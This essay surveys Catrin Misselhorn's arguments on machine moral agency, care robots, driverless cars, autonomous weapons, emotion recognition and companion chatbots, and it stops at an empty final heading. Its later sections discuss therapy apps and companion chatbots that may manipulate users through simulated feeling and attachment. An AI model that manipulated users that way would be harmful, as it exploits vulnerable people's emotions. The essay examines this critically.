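# Catrin Misselhorn's public interventions in the German debate on AI ethics

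## Who Misselhorn is and why she says machines can act morally

Catrin Misselhorn is a German philosopher of technology who works on whether machines can make moral decisions and whether people should let them. She has been professor of philosophy in Göttingen since 2019, and held the chair of philosophy of science and technology in Stuttgart from 2012 to 2019. She completed her doctorate in Tübingen in 2003 and her habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, there in 2010. The career summary on the University of Göttingen's *Prof. Dr. Catrin Misselhorn* page also lists her at an emotion research centre in Geneva in 2007–2008, well before she wrote about machines that read feelings. The academy of sciences in Göttingen elected her a full member in 2024, according to IfKI's *Alles nur Fake?* (2026), the notice for a public lecture in Hamburg.

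Misselhorn has written three books for general readers, all published by Reclam, which German schoolchildren know for its cheap paperback classics. *Grundfragen der Maschinenethik* (Basic Issues in Machine Ethics) came out in 2018 and reached a fifth edition in 2022. A book on AI and empathy followed in 2021 and one on AI and art in 2023.

She has written shorter pieces for the Federal Agency for Civic Education and, in 2019, for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is close to the Christian Democrats. *Die Zeit*, the *Frankfurter Rundschau*, public radio stations and the magazine of the ADAC, the German motorists' club, have interviewed her. In March 2018 she spoke at a forum on the future of the media, and her slides are available as Misselhorn (2018), *Programmierte Moral*. Professional journals have also interviewed her. In *Wir brauchen ein Subjekt als Gegenüber* ("We need a subject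 as our counterpart"), Heinicke (2024) asked her about AI in therapy for a psychotherapists' magazine.

### The essay of 2018

Her most compact statement of the basic position is "Machine ethics and 'artificial morality': can and should machines act morally?", published in issue 6–8/2018 of *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte* (From Politics and Contemporary History, pages 29–33). The Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) publishes this journal as a supplement to the parliamentary weekly *Das Parlament*. In each issue, scholars and journalists write about one theme for general readers. In the opening overview of this issue, bpb's *APuZ 6–8/2018 kurz gefasst* (2018), the editors promise to explain the project of moral machines and the controversy about it. The issue also includes an interview with the roboticist Raúl Rojas and the novelist Thea Dorn, and an essay by Oliver Bendel, who builds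 moral machines.

Misselhorn defines machine ethics as a field between computer science and philosophy that aims at machines able to make moral decisions and carry them out. On her slides of the same spring, she distinguishes it from the older ethics of technology, which is usually understood as an ethics for people who deal with machines. Machine ethics develops an ethics for the machines themselves. When builders use methods of artificial intelligence for this purpose, she calls it artificial morality. She writes that artificial intelligence aims to model or simulate human cognitive abilities, while artificial morality aims to equip systems with the capacity for moral decision and action. She kept that sentence almost unchanged in the Adenauer Foundation paper, *Roboterethik*. She needs to argue for this claim, because it is harder to defend the idea that machines can have a moral capacity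 than the idea that they can simulate one.

One might object that a care robot or a driverless car decides nothing, because its programmers made the decisions when they wrote the code. Misselhorn answers with examples from games. A chess program plays far better than the people who wrote it, and they cannot predict each of its moves. AlphaGo Zero started with only the basic rules of Go, played against itself, and soon beat the earlier program that had defeated some of the world's best human players. As systems improve, their developers can plan less and less of what a system will do in a particular case. These examples show that the programmers did not choose each move, but not yet that the program chose it, since the result of a roulette spin is unpredictable too.

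### Being the source of one's own behaviour

According to Misselhorn, philosophers of action require an agent to be the source of what it does and to be able to act on reasons. She treats both conditions as matters of degree, so she can attribute some agency to a machine without claiming that it has the same degree of agency as a person.

One tradition takes the first requirement to mean that the agent must start an action that no earlier cause brought about. Philosophers usually trace this idea to Aristotle, and Roderick Chisholm revived it in the 1960s. No computer could meet this requirement, and it is doubtful whether people do. Misselhorn sets it aside as contested and unnecessary. She instead uses three weaker conditions from a 2004 paper by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders on the morality of artificial agents. The system must interact with its surroundings (interactivity), adjust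 to some extent when conditions change (adaptivity), and be able to begin an activity without direct human intervention (basic autonomy).

A home-care system might detect that its user has not moved for a while, wait longer at night than by day before reacting, and phone a relative without anyone pressing a button. Such a system meets all three conditions. On a generous reading, a good thermostat does too, since it responds to the room's temperature, adjusts to the weather and switches the heating on by itself. Misselhorn calls this form of self-origination primitive, and the thermostat is not a problem for her account as long as the second requirement excludes it from the class of agents.

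### Acting for reasons

For the second requirement, she uses a model that goes back to David Hume, in which a reason for action combines a belief with a pro-attitude, such as a wish. In her example, she goes to the library because she wants to borrow a certain book and believes the library has it. Neither the wish nor the belief alone would give her a reason to go. Some philosophers, including Michael Bratman, add an intention, which commits a person to a plan for getting what they want.

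Philosophers disagree about whether an agent must have inner states that correspond to beliefs and wishes, or whether it is enough that an observer can make sense of its behaviour in those terms. Daniel Dennett defended the second view. Christian List and Philip Pettit, writing about group agents such as companies, required matching inner states. Misselhorn does not choose between them. She argues that Hume's model applies to machines even on the stricter view, provided that the machine has the right representations.

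An example from Rojas in the bpb issue shows why it is better for Misselhorn to meet the strict view. Small robots that push cubes about at random will eventually leave a heap in the middle of the arena, and onlookers conclude that the robots are building a tower together. The robots have no internal representation of a tower, yet they would pass a test based on what onlookers find natural to say. The robot ethicists Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen come closer to such a test. According to Loh's survey of the field, *Roboterethik*, they hold that if a machine outwardly resembles a person in a moral situation, it at least makes sense to speak of a moral agent. Misselhorn also requires something inside the machine.

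Misselhorn points to the belief-desire-intention model, a way of building software that draws on Bratman's theory of human planning. Such a program keeps its information about the world in one store, which it updates from sensor readings, and its goals in another. It checks which goals it can currently pursue, commits to one, selects a plan, and follows the plan until it succeeds or new information makes it pointless. Misselhorn calls the symbols in these stores functionally equivalent to opinions, wishes and intentions because they play roughly the same role in the program as those states do in a person. She considers a system an agent if it originates its behaviour and acts on such states.

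### When the reasons are moral

For Misselhorn, a system has a simple form of moral agency when it acts on moral reasons. This requires representations of moral values that play the roles just described. Her example is a system that holds patient autonomy as a pro-attitude. If it comes to believe that a situation violates this value, it will try to change the situation so that the value holds again.

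She doesn't develop the example further, but we can do so using one of her own questions about care, which is how often and how insistently a system should remind someone to take their medicine. Suppose it has reminded an old man four times in an hour, and each time he has answered that he has decided to skip the evening tablet. The system stores his answers as beliefs. From these and what it represents about autonomy, it derives the further belief that another reminder would override his decision. It then forms the intention to stop, picks a plan (silence until morning, a note in the log) and executes it. If it did not represent autonomy as a value, it would respond to the same answers with a fifth reminder. That value affects what the system does that evening only because the system also has the relevant belief. The system doesn't need to feel anything for the man to do any of this. It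 has functional moral agency because its internal states play the role that moral beliefs, values and intentions play in people.

Misselhorn says that such a system has to weigh the user's self-determination against risks to health, but her account of moral agency does not settle which should prevail. A system that always put the man's blood pressure ahead of his wishes would still act on moral reasons, so it would be a moral agent, though one with poor judgement.

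The word "moral" raises a deeper difficulty. A hotel's telephone system may hold a do-not-disturb setting that blocks calls to a room. This setting functions much as patient autonomy does in the care system, by stopping an action that would intrude on somebody. If the label on the variable makes the difference, moral agency is very easy to achieve. Misselhorn could reply that a state represents autonomy only if it responds to many different ways of overriding a person and combines with beliefs about what that person wants. This would exclude the hotel telephone, and probably a crude care system too. Her theory can accommodate such a requirement, but she does not set one in the essay, and the number of existing machines that qualify depends heavily on how strict it is.

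### What she withholds from machines

Misselhorn argues that machines lack the full moral agency that people typically have. A moral machine normally works within one area of application, while human morality can extend to any part of life. Machines so far also do not really have consciousness, she writes, in the sense of the subjective experience needed to feel compassion or guilt. Nor do they have free will, which she describes as the possibility of deciding against an option one has recognised as moral. Finally, they cannot reflect on their moral decisions and the values behind them, justify those values, or change them independently. From this last point she concludes that machines act morally without bearing moral responsibility.

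She does not see any of this as an obstacle to building useful systems. A care system can respect a refusal without feeling sympathy for the person who refuses. It should not be free to choose wrongly, because the user needs protection from wrong choices. If a machine did have consciousness, free will or the capacity for moral reflection, people might have obligations towards it, which would complicate its use. She considers such machines unnecessary for the purpose and undesirable, though she does not say they are impossible.

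Dorn expresses the opposing intuition in the interview at the front of the issue, when she asks what it means to fill the roads with vehicles that do not care whether they have run somebody over. Misselhorn can accept this description. On her account, a car that does not care cannot be guilty, but it can still brake because it represents a life as worth more than a bumper. She cannot claim that the car cares about the life, though, and for many readers caring is a large part of what "moral" means.

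Her treatment of freedom is weaker. She accepts functional equivalents for beliefs and wishes, and in a footnote mentions researchers who accept them for emotions too, but she offers none for free will. Yet a belief-desire-intention program with several goals can represent an action as a violation of autonomy and still perform it because another goal carries more weight. In functional terms, that looks like acting against one's moral judgement. Objecting that this is not freedom, since the weights settled the outcome, replaces the functional standard with a more demanding one, and she does not explain why free will should have to meet that standard when belief does not.

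### Bendel's lower threshold

Bendel, a professor of business informatics and ethics at the Swiss university FHNW, does not answer Misselhorn directly in his companion essay, but he reaches a similar conclusion from a practical angle. He argues that some machines are new and strange subjects of morality. They are neither good nor evil, because that would require a will. But they can register options and choose among them by applying a moral rule or estimating consequences, which he thinks animals cannot do. He compares most existing moral machines to human fundamentalists, who stubbornly follow the rules drummed into them.

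Bendel's own creations include LADYBIRD, a robot vacuum cleaner that stops when it detects a ladybird. He considers it a moral machine. It is less clear whether Misselhorn would, although a robot vacuum cleaner is also the first example on her slides. A bare rule that links detecting a ladybird to stopping contains no belief and no pro-attitude that could combine with other beliefs in other situations. A robot that had the goal of sparing small animals, and worked out that a ladybird on the carpet was in danger, would be more like her patient-autonomy system. The two robots might behave identically in the living room, so under Misselhorn's theory, unlike Bendel's, observing a machine's behaviour is not enough to tell whether it is a moral agent.

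Misselhorn and Bendel also differ over who makes a machine's decisions. Misselhorn wants to tie the machine's choice less closely to its programmers. Bendel says that a driverless car cannot avoid deciding, and that even driving straight on in an accident is a decision the developer or programmer gave it. He says that machine ethics, for now, simulates human morality. "Simulates" is the more cautious word and, for a rule-bound machine like LADYBIRD, the more accurate one. Bendel supports Misselhorn most when he responds to people who refuse to speak of machine decisions at all. He observes that anyone who takes so extreme a position will find it hard to say anything about machines, even whether robots play football.

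### The sceptics

Those who refuse have better arguments than Bendel allows. In a speech at the Katholikentag, the national gathering of German Catholics, Karsten Wendland attacked the image of the thinking machine: "Nothing is being thought there. We merely call it that." Wendland (2022) went on to argue in *Dürfen Maschinen denken (können)?* that a digital computer contains no thinking subject and nothing alive that could think in the way each of us knows from experience. If action requires such a subject, the patient-autonomy system does not act.

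Misselhorn has already granted much of this. Wendland defines thinking by what it is like from within, and Misselhorn denies that machines have any such inner life. They still disagree about whether belief and action need it. She thinks they don't, because the Humean model explains an action by what the states behind it do, whatever they feel like. That is a respectable position in the philosophy of mind, but she presupposes it in the essay more than she defends it, so a reader who thinks there can be no belief without a believer will find little there to change their mind.

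The philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin and his co-author Dorothea Winter raise a different problem. In a newspaper article on ChatGPT, which the Bavarian research institute bidt summarises, they called such chatbots "ultimately large, highly effective plagiarism machines without source citations". They argued that the systems mostly get the syntax right but have no semantics, so the systems arrange words without meaning anything by them. Plagiarism is a poor description of what current models do, but the argument about semantics does not depend on it. That argument was aimed at chatbots, but it also applies to Misselhorn's 2018 case, which relies on the word "representation". A symbol that an engineer has named AUTONOMY represents autonomy to the engineer, but the system can act on a moral reason only if the symbol means something in the system.

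Her best reply is the same one she needed for the hotel telephone example. For a functionalist, a state's meaning depends on how it responds to the world and what it leads to. A care system has cameras, microphones and a user whose refusals change what it does next, so its symbols are more closely connected to what they represent than words in a text are. This reply defends a well-built care system fairly well, but it helps less with a program that has only ever processed text.

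### Language models

In 2023 Misselhorn wrote "Ethics by Chat?", an essay for the philosophy blog praefaktisch.de about large language models and machine ethics. Chatbots meet some of the criteria she set out five years earlier, since they interact with users and adapt to what users have written. A plain chatbot lacks basic autonomy because it waits for a prompt, but the same model running as an agent on a long task takes many steps that nobody individually requested, so the first requirement is now fairly easy to meet.

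It is harder to establish whether a language model acts for reasons, because it has no separate stores for beliefs, goals and intentions. Whatever values it has are spread across billions of numerical weights, and no engineer entered patient autonomy as a separate item. In *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, Meier (2026) compared ChatGPT with METHAD, an algorithm for medical ethics that he helped to develop. Both assess cases using the same established principles of medical ethics, including respect for autonomy. METHAD uses a fuzzy cognitive map, a network whose weighted links show how strongly one factor affects another, and Meier found that the two systems differ considerably in how interpretable they are. One can look in such a map for the place where autonomy enters the calculation, but looking for it in ChatGPT would take a research project.

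A further worry is that a model's moral decisions may be unstable. Robophilosophy's *A Look Back at GOODBOT* describes a study in which Şahan Hatemo, at Bendel's university, had the open model Llama-2-13B-chat decide the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway tram from five people towards one. The study used eight personas to look for bias and stereotypes. If a stereotype can change the model's decision, it is hard to say which value the model acted on.

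Misselhorn mentioned belief-desire-intention programs in 2018 as a particularly clear case but did not limit her theory to them, so it does not exclude language models. Language models easily pass Dennett's test, while whether they pass List and Pettit's depends on what researchers find inside them. Misselhorn seems willing to extend agency to generative systems. According to IfKI's notice for the Hamburg lecture, AI can function as an aesthetic agent but cannot bear aesthetic responsibility. She made the same distinction about morality eight years earlier.

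Misselhorn's 2018 claim that machines cannot reflect on their values or justify them has become harder to defend than her other claims from that year. When asked why it advised respecting a patient's refusal, a present-day chatbot will give reasons, weigh them against the opposing case and often revise its answer if the user objects. This may still not be reflection in Misselhorn's sense, because the reasons the chatbot gives need not be the ones that produced its advice, and revising an answer within one conversation does not change the values it acquired in training.

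## Whether machines should decide in care, traffic and war

In the last part of the 2018 essay, after discussing what machines can do, Misselhorn considers what people should let them do. She lists arguments for and against giving machines moral capacities, and concludes that the weight of these arguments depends partly on where the machine is used.

### The arguments for moral machines

Misselhorn first argues that moral machines are unavoidable, an argument she presented on her slides in three steps. The more complex and autonomous machines become, the more they need to regulate their own behaviour. This brings them into situations that call for moral decisions. Developers therefore have to build machines that can make such decisions with some independence. The alternative would be for a person to watch the machine constantly and take over whenever a moral question arises. She says in the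 essay that this will often be impractical because there are too few staff, the decision has to be made too quickly, the place is too dangerous, or human intervention is itself a risk.

This argument works only if people are going to use such machines, and nobody has to send a robot into a nursing home or a war. Misselhorn accepts this in her later academic work, where she calls the inevitability conditional and asks in which areas, if any, people should use moral machines. In his interview in the bpb issue, Rojas suggests two ways to avoid needing them. He thinks engineers should not build some machines at all, such as hospital robots that reduce patients' contact with other people. For driverless cars, he wants larger distances, lower speeds and lighter materials, so that dilemmas do not arise. These measures would hardly prevent every dilemma, but engineers can reduce the number of moral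 decisions a machine faces as well as prepare it to make them.

Her other arguments are about the benefits of machines that respect human values. Technology is supposed to make life easier, and such machines may do this better. They may also act better than people, because they don't panic, give in to temptation or put their own interests first. They can choose in a fraction of a second, when no human could decide consciously. A car's manufacturer does have interests of its own, though, and these may favor protecting passengers over pedestrians, because passengers buy the car.

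Misselhorn also expects ethics to benefit. Everyday morality is fragmented and partly contradictory, but a computer needs consistent instructions, so its builders would have to resolve the contradictions, at least within its area of use. They might also learn how moral capacities work in people. If every attempt to implement a theory of these capacities fails, that is some evidence that people do not work that way either.

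### What a fixed rule takes away

Misselhorn doubts that removing contradictions is always an improvement. Suppose a driverless car must endanger either its passengers or children playing in the road. A consistent program must fix the choice before anyone gets into the car. She suspects that such a choice may not do justice to the complexity of the situation or to what it means for the people in it. Some moral conflicts may have no general solution, and a consistent rule for them only hides the difficulty.

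She also objects that a driverless car takes away the passenger's freedom to choose whether to risk their own life for the children. A human driver could make that choice on the spot, but in the driverless car somebody else has made it in advance.

The objection about freedom conflicts with the argument from speed. If people cannot decide consciously in a fraction of a second, a driver who swerves is mostly reacting, and the car's program takes away less freedom than Misselhorn suggests. A manufacturer could increase the owner's freedom by letting them choose a setting at home, with time to think. But the owner would also be choosing for the children in the road, who have no say in the setting.

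### Care and the test of consent

Misselhorn distinguishes the applications by two conditions. The system should be able to adapt to its user's moral views, and nobody should have to use it against their will. She thinks a care system in a private home can meet both. If it does, the user keeps control over the values that guide it, which largely answers the objection about freedom.

Her question about medicine reminders shows what adapting would involve. In a hypothetical case, Mrs Albers and Mr Brandt take the same tablet every evening. Mrs Albers counts health twice as heavily as being left alone, and Mr Brandt does the reverse. A first reminder brings six points of health benefit and one point of intrusion, a second brings three and two, and a third brings one and four. For Mrs Albers, the system doubles the health points, so it gives two reminders (12 against 1, then 6 against 2) but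 not a third (2 against 4). For Mr Brandt, it doubles the intrusion points, so it stops after one reminder (6 against 2, then 3 against 4). It could also remind her aloud and him only with a light.

In DWIH New York's *An Interview with Dr. Catrin Misselhorn*, Misselhorn said she was "dreaming of" a care system that adapts to how its users weigh different values. *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot. Design and Implementation* (Misselhorn, 2019) describes how to approach designing one, and she returned to the idea in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2020.

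Misselhorn proposes a hybrid of rule-based and learned morality. In a purely rule-based system, programmers write in moral principles and the machine applies them to each case, but abstract principles are hard to apply to particular situations. A system that learned its morality entirely from data would be hard to predict and might put its user at risk. In the hybrid, the designers fix a framework of values, which Misselhorn takes from Martha Nussbaum's capabilities approach, an ethical theory about what people must be able to do and be to live a decent life. The system then learns how its own user weighs those values, through training and continued interaction. It could learn that Mr Brandt cares more about being left alone than about a missed tablet, but the framework would prevent it from learning to ignore his health altogether.

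Misselhorn offers a conceptual design and the steps needed to implement it, not results from a working system. She told DWIH New York that prototypes of machines with moral capacities existed in care and service robotics, but none was on the market. So there is no evidence yet that the kind of system she proposes would learn people's values correctly.

The system could easily get a person's values wrong. If Mr Brandt waves the reminder away because he is tired, it may infer that he values his independence, when he would have wanted a second reminder if asked that morning. It also has to distinguish a person who refuses the tablet from one who has forgotten what it is for. Misselhorn limits this second problem in her 2019 Adenauer Foundation paper by saying that the system suits only people who can make basic decisions about their lives but are too physically impaired to live at home without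 care. The restriction is sensible, but it excludes many people with dementia, who are among those most in need of care.

In a later paper, *Machine Ethics in Care*, she discusses whether such a system should be a "moral avatar" of the person it cares for, acting in their place and on their moral standards rather than its own. This fits her emphasis on autonomy well, provided the system has learned the person's standards correctly.

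### Kehl's objection

Christoph Kehl, who works for the office that advises the German parliament on technology, takes a different approach to care robots in the same bpb issue. He argues that one cannot judge a robot only by the task it takes over, because automating one task can change care work as a whole. To use a robot, a care home has to standardise its procedures, define quality standards and adapt its rooms. His best evidence comes from electronic record-keeping, which was also supposed to save nurses time. According to the studies he cites, it also standardised the relationship between nurses and patients, which came to follow a "machine logic". He fears that homes under financial pressure will keep the parts of care that a procedure can describe and neglect the rest.

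Misselhorn's two conditions do not protect against this. They apply to one person and one system, while Kehl describes what happens to an institution. A resident may refuse the robot and still live in a home that has cut its night staff because most other residents accepted it. If no human carer is available, the right to refuse is worth little. Kehl also reports that developers were turning from private homes to care homes, where robots would be used for more of the day and pay off better. Misselhorn's example is a private home, where her conditions are easiest to meet.

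Kehl does not reject care robots, which he says could give staff more time for people. He says that completely replacing human carers is neither technically realistic nor anyone's declared aim. He was writing about much weaker machines than today's. After almost twenty years of development, the household robot Care-O-bot 4 was going to guide customers around shops, because it could not yet handle objects safely enough for care. Better robots could do this, but his objection would still apply, because a care home has more reason to reorganise around a robot that works well.

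### Why traffic does not meet the test

A driverless car might learn its owner's values as well as a care system does, but its decisions also affect people who never agreed to them. Misselhorn mentions pedestrians, cyclists and children in the interview with DWIH New York. She argues that cars need generally binding rules because these people cannot opt out of traffic.

She is confident that a society whose members disagree about ethics can find such rules. She cites the German laws on abortion and assisted dying, which she says most people can accept even when the laws do not exactly match their own moral views. The comparison is weaker than it looks, as she has acknowledged in her academic work. Those laws let people choose within limits, whereas a rule for a car in an unavoidable accident has to determine the outcome.

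According to the editorial of the bpb issue, a German ethics commission on automated driving had already held in June 2017 that a car must not select victims by personal features such as age or sex. The commission thought that a general program to reduce the number of people hurt might be acceptable.

Misselhorn questions even that general program in her Adenauer Foundation paper. To minimise harm, engineers have to give the car a cost function, a formula that rates how bad each possible outcome is so that the car can choose the least bad one. She compares this to choosing targets for a weapon, because the formula determines in advance whom the car will hit if it cannot avoid a collision. She argues that programming cars this way presupposes a moral duty to injure or kill innocent people when doing so prevents something worse.

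Such a duty is hard to reconcile with German law. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane, and found that doing so would always violate the passengers' human dignity. Some lawyers have proposed a compromise, under which killing innocent people remains wrong but there is still a duty to kill as few as possible. Misselhorn replies that if the killing remains wrong, its victims have a right to defend themselves. One person would then have a duty to do something that another has a right to prevent, which she thinks does not fit the unconditional character of moral duties.

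This last step is open to doubt. A prosecutor's duty to seek the conviction of someone she believes guilty does not contradict the accused's right to resist it. The comparison with the plane is also incomplete. The passengers on a hijacked plane are particular people whom the pilot would kill on purpose. When engineers write a rule for all cars, nobody knows yet who will be in the accident, and a rule that reduces the number of victims lowers the risk for everyone. The rule still harms the person it eventually kills, but that person, unlike the passengers on the plane, had a reason to accept it beforehand.

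The court's ruling also underlies Ferdinand von Schirach's play *Terror* (2016), in which a fighter pilot is on trial for shooting down a hijacked Lufthansa plane that was heading for a full football stadium. The audience decides whether he is guilty. Misselhorn wrote an essay about the play and self-driving cars in 2020. The year before, she had written for a banking readership in *Der Bank-Blog*. A 2026 article on the play, *Ferdinand von Schirach*, finds that the audience vote reveals a gap between the majority's moral intuition and the likely legal outcome. This is a problem for Misselhorn's hope that most people could accept binding rules for cars, because many people seem willing to sacrifice a few to save many, and the constitution may not allow the rule they would prefer.

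### Three guidelines

Misselhorn ends the Adenauer Foundation paper with three guidelines for general readers. Artificial systems should always promote people's self-determination and not impair it. They should not decide whether people live or die. People must always keep control and take responsibility for what these systems do.

The adaptive care system follows from the guideline on self-determination. The guideline on life and death is much harder to apply to cars. If a car cannot avoid hitting someone, staying in its lane also determines who dies, whether or not its programmers call that a decision. Strictly applied, the guideline would keep fully autonomous cars off any road where such an accident could happen, even if they killed far fewer people than human drivers do. In the 2018 essay, Misselhorn mentions the gain in safety as something to weigh, but the guideline leaves no room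 for weighing it because it forbids such decisions outright.

### Three arguments against autonomous weapons

Weapons fail the test for the same reason as cars, since a civilian living in a war zone cannot opt out. In *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, Misselhorn (2024) also argues that even if killing in war can be permissible, it is wrong to leave the decision to kill to a machine.

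Her main opponent is the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, who designed an ethics module for autonomous weapons. The module is meant to allow an attack only if the target is legitimate, the attack brings a military advantage, the means are proportionate and unnecessary suffering is kept as low as possible. One person can stop an attack that the system has selected, but it takes two people to order an attack that it has blocked. Arkin expects such weapons to obey the law of war better than soldiers do and so to save civilian lives.

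Misselhorn adopts the philosopher Robert Sparrow's argument that killing in war is permissible only if someone is responsible for it. On this view, armies must not use autonomous weapons, because nobody is responsible if such a weapon commits a crime that nobody intended, foresaw or could control. In Arkin's system, an operator accepts responsibility by entering a name and duty number. Misselhorn replies that this acceptance may be meaningless, because people cannot watch a screen attentively for hours and then intervene within seconds, and because the operator may know only what the system reports.

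Alex Leveringhaus argues that the human ability to act otherwise, for example by showing mercy, has a value of its own. A soldier who comes upon a naked enemy soldier may legally shoot him, but may see a vulnerable human being and decide not to, whereas a machine would fire. Misselhorn objects that this ability is not always valuable. Using Leveringhaus's example of a bank robber who has taken a hostage, she argues that letting the robber get away out of pity may be wrong if shooting him is the only way to free the hostage. If there were a duty to kill in war, mercy would be misplaced there too.

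She therefore adds her own argument that no such duty exists. The law of war permits soldiers to kill but does not directly oblige them to. As she reads Arkin, a permitted killing becomes a duty when it is also a military necessity. But he recognises five degrees of necessity, and a single attack on a convoy rarely decides a war. A duty based on such necessity would also come in degrees, while she holds that duties are strict. If killing is only permitted, someone has to decide in each case whether to kill and answer for that choice. She concludes that the decision must not be left to a machine, and that the other two arguments rest on this one.

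The hostage example weakens this argument. If someone can have a duty to shoot the robber, a soldier can presumably have a duty to shoot a gunman who is about to massacre villagers. Such cases occur in war, even if most attacks on convoys are not among them. Her argument would then rule out autonomous weapons in most of a war but not in all of it. Duties can also outweigh one another, so necessity could come in degrees and still create a duty.

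### Would better compliance change the answer?

If Arkin is right about compliance, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. Misselhorn grants for the sake of argument that his prediction about how the weapons would behave may be correct. She objects that using them would be wrong in itself, even if it led to better results.

*Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* supports this strategy. It recommends relying on the principle that only humans should make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield. Opponents of the weapons often argue that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, but engineers might solve that problem, and the argument implies that attacking soldiers with such weapons is acceptable as long as civilians are safe.

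*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), an article on the American Philosophical Association's blog, takes the opposite side. It opposes a ban for now and holds that any objection must outweigh the strong moral reasons for developing the weapons. It also points out that many existing weapons already leave people only the decision of whom to target, which is the decision Misselhorn wants to protect. But her point about operators who know only what the system reports applies to these weapons too, so leaving that decision to a human may protect less than she hopes.

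In *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Dombrovszki argues that philosophers are unfair to autonomous weapons, because almost every argument against them also works against self-driving cars, which philosophers treat much more constructively. Misselhorn sees a similar parallel but uses it to cast doubt on the cars. It counts in the cars' favour that they kill only when something goes wrong, whereas the weapons are meant to kill.

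Misselhorn's public position hardened. In her 2018 essay, she reported the promise of more humane warfare and asked for general rules, without saying whether they should allow autonomous weapons. In the Adenauer Foundation paper of February 2019, she wrote that a human being should always make the decision to kill a particular person. But she traces the argument behind this position, that there is no duty to kill, to her 2018 book.

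The German parliament's technology office also covered the subject in a report, *Autonome Waffensysteme* (Grünwald and Kehl, 2020). In United Nations talks, Germany has since 2022 held a narrower position than Misselhorn's. It says states should outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and regulate other weapons with autonomous functions.

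## Emotion recognition, companion chatbots and therapy apps

Unlike cars and weapons, companion chatbots pass the test of consent, because nobody has to download them and they put no bystanders at risk. Misselhorn still distrusts them because of what machines that read or imitate feelings do to their own users. She surveys these machines in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Empathie* (2021), her book on AI and empathy. In 2024 she discussed their use in psychotherapy with Heinicke, a therapist.

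She does not reject such machines outright. In the preface to the book, she asks in which areas they make sense and are desirable. In the same year, she wrote about living with AI for the magazine of the German Federal Cultural Foundation. In their *Editorial*, Völckers and Haß introduce her subject as the question of whether natural and artificial intelligence can live together once people stop seeing the relationship as one of subjugation.

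### Software that reads feelings

Emotion AI covers systems that infer people's feelings from face, voice or text, and systems that imitate feelings. Misselhorn points out that a machine can recognise an emotion and respond suitably without having any. Companies hope to use such systems to understand customers and staff, to judge how motivated pupils are, or to match the lighting at home to the residents' mood. *Normative Issues of Affective Computing* adds other uses, including the surveillance of public spaces and interviews in migration control.

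The psychologist Paul Ekman, who strongly influenced the field, held that people across cultures recognise certain basic emotions from the face alone. He originally listed six: fear, joy, anger, sadness, surprise and disgust. Misselhorn's account of emotions suggests that this is a narrow basis for recognising them. She writes that an emotion is about something and evaluates it in a particular way. In her example, Julia is sad that Germany has gone out of the World Cup in the group stage because she sees it as a loss. If she saw it as an embarrassment, she would feel shame. Fear of a stock-market crash does not seem to come with any particular facial expression.

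A camera may therefore detect that Julia looks unhappy but not what she is unhappy about. Current AI models can partly make up for this by also analysing what she has written about the match, but then they rely on her own account of her feelings.

Misselhorn objects on moral grounds to software that analyses a patient's voice and face. She told Heinicke that it intrudes deeply into the private and even the intimate sphere. She also argued that someone who counters the patient's own description of their situation with a machine's diagnosis, and says "in reality you feel like this", treats the patient like a machine and ignores their self-determination.

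The complaint about privacy applies even if the software makes no mistakes, since accurate software would reveal more. The complaint about overriding people is harder to sustain in general. People do misjudge their own feelings, and a good therapist sometimes tells a patient who insists he is just tired that he sounds angry. The therapist offers this as an interpretation the patient can dispute, and software could be used to make the same kind of suggestion. An insurer or clinic overrides the patient when it gives the software's score more weight than his answer. In migration control, the applicant is in a poor position to dispute the score.

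Misselhorn is wary even of modest uses of AI in diagnosis. When Heinicke suggested that AI could help patients fill in questionnaires, she asked whether working out an answer wasn't already part of the therapy. He replied that many questionnaires require only a quick yes or no, as a snapshot, and that help could be a relief for some patients. Her point applies better to open questions than to yes-or-no ones.

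### From anthropomorphism to manipulation

Her argument about imitated feeling starts from anthropomorphism, the human tendency to treat lifeless things as if they had minds and feelings. She gave Heinicke the example of ELIZA, a very simple psychotherapy program from the 1960s that some users felt understood them very well. Misselhorn takes this as evidence of how strong the tendency is, not of the program's quality.

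In her book, Misselhorn compares empathy with robots to an optical illusion. Just as two lines can still look unequal after someone has measured them and found them equal, a user who knows that an app feels nothing may still be touched when it writes that it is sorry.

Misselhorn also considers whether therapy apps are manipulative. An app could advise a sad person to go for a walk, which she considers not a bad idea, and could do so in neutral language. But perhaps a therapy app only works if it seems to be someone who feels compassion. If so, she says, such apps are always manipulative, because they appeal to mechanisms below the level of conscious thought. She considers this a problem even when the manipulation benefits the patient.

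In *Soziale Roboter aus ethischer Sicht*, Bendel and Kreis argue that a humanlike design is not deceptive in itself, because shop-window mannequins would then be deceptive too. They suggest that deception begins when someone uses the design specifically to make people overlook or misunderstand something. As a remedy, they discuss Bendel's proposal to borrow the alienation effect from Bertolt Brecht's theatre by having the robot occasionally break the illusion and say that it is only a machine. They add that nobody has studied whether the effect wears off.

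Misselhorn's comparison with optical illusions is a reason to expect little from reminders that the app is a machine, because users already know this. Misselhorn can therefore concede that an honest app deceives nobody and still call it manipulative if it influences people in a way that their knowledge does not control.

### Does consent make a difference?

This last step needs a premise that she does not defend in the interview, namely that influencing people in ways that bypass their judgment is manipulation even if they have agreed to it. Films are a counterexample. A viewer who weeps at an actor's grief knows that it is imitated but cannot help weeping, and bought the ticket partly for that reason. In *Gefühle der Zukunft*, Weber-Guskar, another philosopher in the German debate, discusses fictions alongside illusions in her chapter on chatbots from ELIZA to Replika. An adult who opens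 a therapy app for comfort, knowing that the sympathy is simulated, is in a similar position to the film viewer, so Misselhorn's "always" is too strong.

Consent to a companion chatbot is less reliable than consent to a film. A film ends after two hours, while the chatbot is available every night and adapts to what its user tells it. The user's attachment grows after they have agreed, and it can weaken their wish to stop. They may have agreed to be comforted without agreeing to features that make leaving painful. Children and people in a crisis, whom Misselhorn names as especially at risk, are also less able to judge what they are agreeing to. Consent therefore answers her objection to simulated feeling as such, but it does much less to excuse a company that profits from the attachment.

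### Replika and paid intimacy

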